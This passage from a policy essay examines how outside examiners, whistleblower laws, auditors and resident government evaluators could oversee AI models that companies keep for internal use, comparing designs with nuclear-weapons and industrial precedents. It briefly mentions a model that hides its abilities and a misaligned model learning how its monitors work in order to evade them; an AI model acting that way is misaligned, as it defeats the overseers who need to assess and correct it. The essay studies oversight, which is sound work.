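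The state still sees only what the company writes. Kwon and Casper point out that SB 53 requires summaries but not the underlying test results, and gives the state no independent way to check them. The law also refers to models that a company uses "extensively" internally but does not define that term. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it on its own code and connects it to new tools in February. If the company classes each change as minor under its own rules, it need not report them separately, and the next quarterly summary may describe a system that has already changed again.

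SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers must give them an anonymous internal channel and report back every month on any investigation. An engineer who is training a model for speed and notices that it hides its abilities may not be covered. A similar rule would not have covered many of the people who knew about the crooked pillars at Chernobyl.

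Older laws mainly protect people who report a crime. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company whose tests show that its new model could plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds weak safeguards, misdescribes the results and releases the model anyway. This probably breaks no law, so an employee who told the government in confidence might have no remedy if the company fired her. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken the law. It would also void any contract term that waived this protection. It covers reports to officials or within the company, but not to journalists. Congress had not passed it when Bullock and Arnold wrote. Even if it became law, it would do little for an employee of a joint secret program if the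 responsible officials already knew about the danger and had accepted it.

Other laws leave different gaps. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, makes developers register every two years and report incidents within 72 hours, but doesn't protect whistleblowers. In the European Union, regulators get a detailed report on a model when the developer puts it on the market. If the model stays inside the company, they mostly get a general description of the company's safety procedures. A 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Energy Department demand code, training data and even model weights. But the department would first have to know which developers to ask, and the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying covers only deployment outside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that a developer could run a powerful system internally for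 years before anyone found out, unless an employee spoke up.

### Testers, auditors and resident evaluators

The US government has begun to arrange outside checks on AI companies, but few of them are binding. The voluntary testing framework of August 2026 gives the government early access to the most advanced models. It applies only when a company plans a release, so it might never cover a model that the company intends to keep for itself. Lawfare reported in October that the order behind the framework disclaims any power to license models. Yet in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models for almost three weeks, so the government can stop a release when it wants to. According to The Information, the government was still refusing in November to publish details of the framework, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the testing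 is.

Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported in early December that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month after that deadline. If so, companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what counts as a good result. Companies will also hire their own auditors, the arrangement that led to so many false passes for polluting plants in Gujarat. The accord could avoid that problem cheaply by pooling the fees and having someone other than the companies assign the auditors.

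The SAFE AI Act would go much further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see models that the developer had no plans to release, talk to the engineers and notice changes between quarterly reports. Transformer reported in December 2026 that the bill was still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The bill and two rival proposals, none of which was law, would let the government block dangerous models.

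Evaluators who spend years in one company may come to see things as the company does. Some may hope for a job there, since AI companies pay far more than governments. The Drell panel found a related problem in the weapons program, where so few people understood the subject that strict conflict-of-interest rules kept experts out of government posts. The panel wanted to let experts serve temporarily and then return to their old jobs. That helps the government find competent examiners, but an examiner who expects to return to a laboratory is less independent of it.

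### How many people should look?

The simplest way to limit leaks is to give different people different amounts of information. Charnock and colleagues would have developers publish general summaries and share the details with regulators or trusted examiners under confidentiality agreements. An examiner would learn how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to make its models fool their monitors. The company would report scores on some tests with each major update, or every 90 days if that came sooner. One reason to keep the details of safeguards confidential is that a misaligned model that learned how its monitors worked could use the information to evade them.

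Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project, wants many more people to examine these programs. He proposes that chief executives publicly promise not to build AGI in secret. Once their models passed agreed scores, companies would publish their best internal results. At least 10,000 outside researchers could query the models a company uses internally, while the company monitored the researchers' activity and kept the weights secret. The company would also publish its argument that the system was safe, and its employees could criticise that argument online without asking permission.

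The security objection to this plan has some merit. One worry is that disclosure would help rival companies. A reader also pointed out that competitors could train their own models on the answers. Developers often use versions of their models that comply with any request, and the reader noted that companies had not trusted academics with those versions. A defender of the plan replied that companies could monitor the researchers. The reader agreed that this could work well, especially if people also checked about one conversation in 1,000. Kokotajlo argues that leaders tend to exaggerate the harm of disclosure, because he expects foreign spies to learn most of the information anyway.

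If each examiner has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking, and the chances are independent, the risk of a leak is about 0.3% with three examiners and about 3% with 30. With 10,000, a leak is practically certain. The three people who read the secret files should therefore be able to see almost everything, while the 10,000 should see only what the program could survive having leaked. For example, people who can only send questions to a model cannot take its weights, and may leak nothing worse than an embarrassing answer.

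The table compares the main designs.

| Design | What the examiner sees | Who appoints or pays | Power to publish or stop work | What a leak could cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drell panel | Secret weapons files | Congress appoints | Published most of its report; could not stop work | Weak points of nuclear weapons |
| Windscale inquiry | Staff and records at the site | The authority under investigation | Government decided what to publish | Weapons secrets and public confidence |
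| Pentagon oversight official | Any intelligence program, on paper | The Pentagon | Reports to superiors; Congress must hear of some matters | Secret operations and sources |
| SB 53 | Summaries the company writes | State officials receive them | No power to stop internal use | Fairly little |
| White House accord auditors | Not yet settled | The company hires them | Not yet settled | Depends on access |
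| SAFE AI Act draft | The company's work from inside | Government | Government could block dangerous models | Research secrets, perhaps weights |
| Kokotajlo's researchers | Answers from internal models and the safety argument | Company grants access | Free to criticise; could not stop work | Ideas for rivals and some misuse |

How much an examiner sees matters less than it might seem. Penney's committee saw everything it asked for, and the public still waited 30 years to read its full report. Drell's panel had an advantage because it worked for Congress, which controlled the weapons budget and could keep asking questions after the panel finished its work. The worst arrangement is probably an examiner who sees a great deal but depends on the program for the next contract and may not tell anyone else. Leaders could then cite the review as outside scrutiny even though it had the same weaknesses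 as an internal one.

A public summary also protects the examiner. In 1999 Drell helped investigate security at the nuclear weapons laboratories for PFIAB, President Clinton's intelligence advisory board. When Clinton requested the investigation, he told the board to release as much of its report as national security allowed. Giving such an order before anyone knows the findings makes it much harder for officials to suppress an unwelcome result by classifying it.

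The artillery shells were repaired quickly even though the problem was kept secret, and publishing a problem doesn't guarantee a response. For the most urgent dangers, an examiner needs the power to halt work for a few days while somebody with more authority decides what to do. No outside examiner in the American weapons case had that power. The laboratory directors waited months after Bush's briefing while the missiles stayed on the bombers.

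### Which designs could an authoritarian state copy?

A ruler could use many of these checks without holding elections, and could keep all the results secret. The ruler could order two AI laboratories to attack each other's models, as Drell's panel proposed for warheads. Each laboratory would have the skill to find faults and, as a rival, a motive to report them. The ruler could also assign inspectors at random, pay them from a central fund and send a second team to repeat some of their tests, as Gujarat's regulator did. China has several capable AI developers, so it could start without training a new profession.

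Rival laboratories would be less effective at checking each other for a danger they shared. If both used the same training method, each might hesitate to call it unsafe for fear of losing its own funding. They might also quietly agree to go easy on each other. Peurifoy's warning went against the interests of his own laboratory, the military and the Energy Department, so a rival's ambition would not have been enough to get it to senior officials.

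An authoritarian state would find it much harder to copy the independent questioning that ended the delay. Glenn did not owe his seat to the Pentagon, and neither Cheney nor the Air Force could stop the senators from questioning the laboratory directors. A Chinese scientist who examined a secret program would still depend on the party for a post, a passport and perhaps freedom. The ruler could promise protection, but the scientist would know that the ruler could also withdraw it.

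Experts from elsewhere come closest to being independent. A professor from Hong Kong helped persuade Beijing in January 2020 that the new virus was spreading between people. Foreign examiners would have even less to fear from the ruler, but he would see each of them as a possible spy. They would also be able to check only what he chose to show them, as foreign experts learned after Chernobyl. He might accept them for a narrow task, such as watching a safety test that both governments had designed. His own officials could not easily fake the result, but he would first have to admit to foreigners that the program existed.
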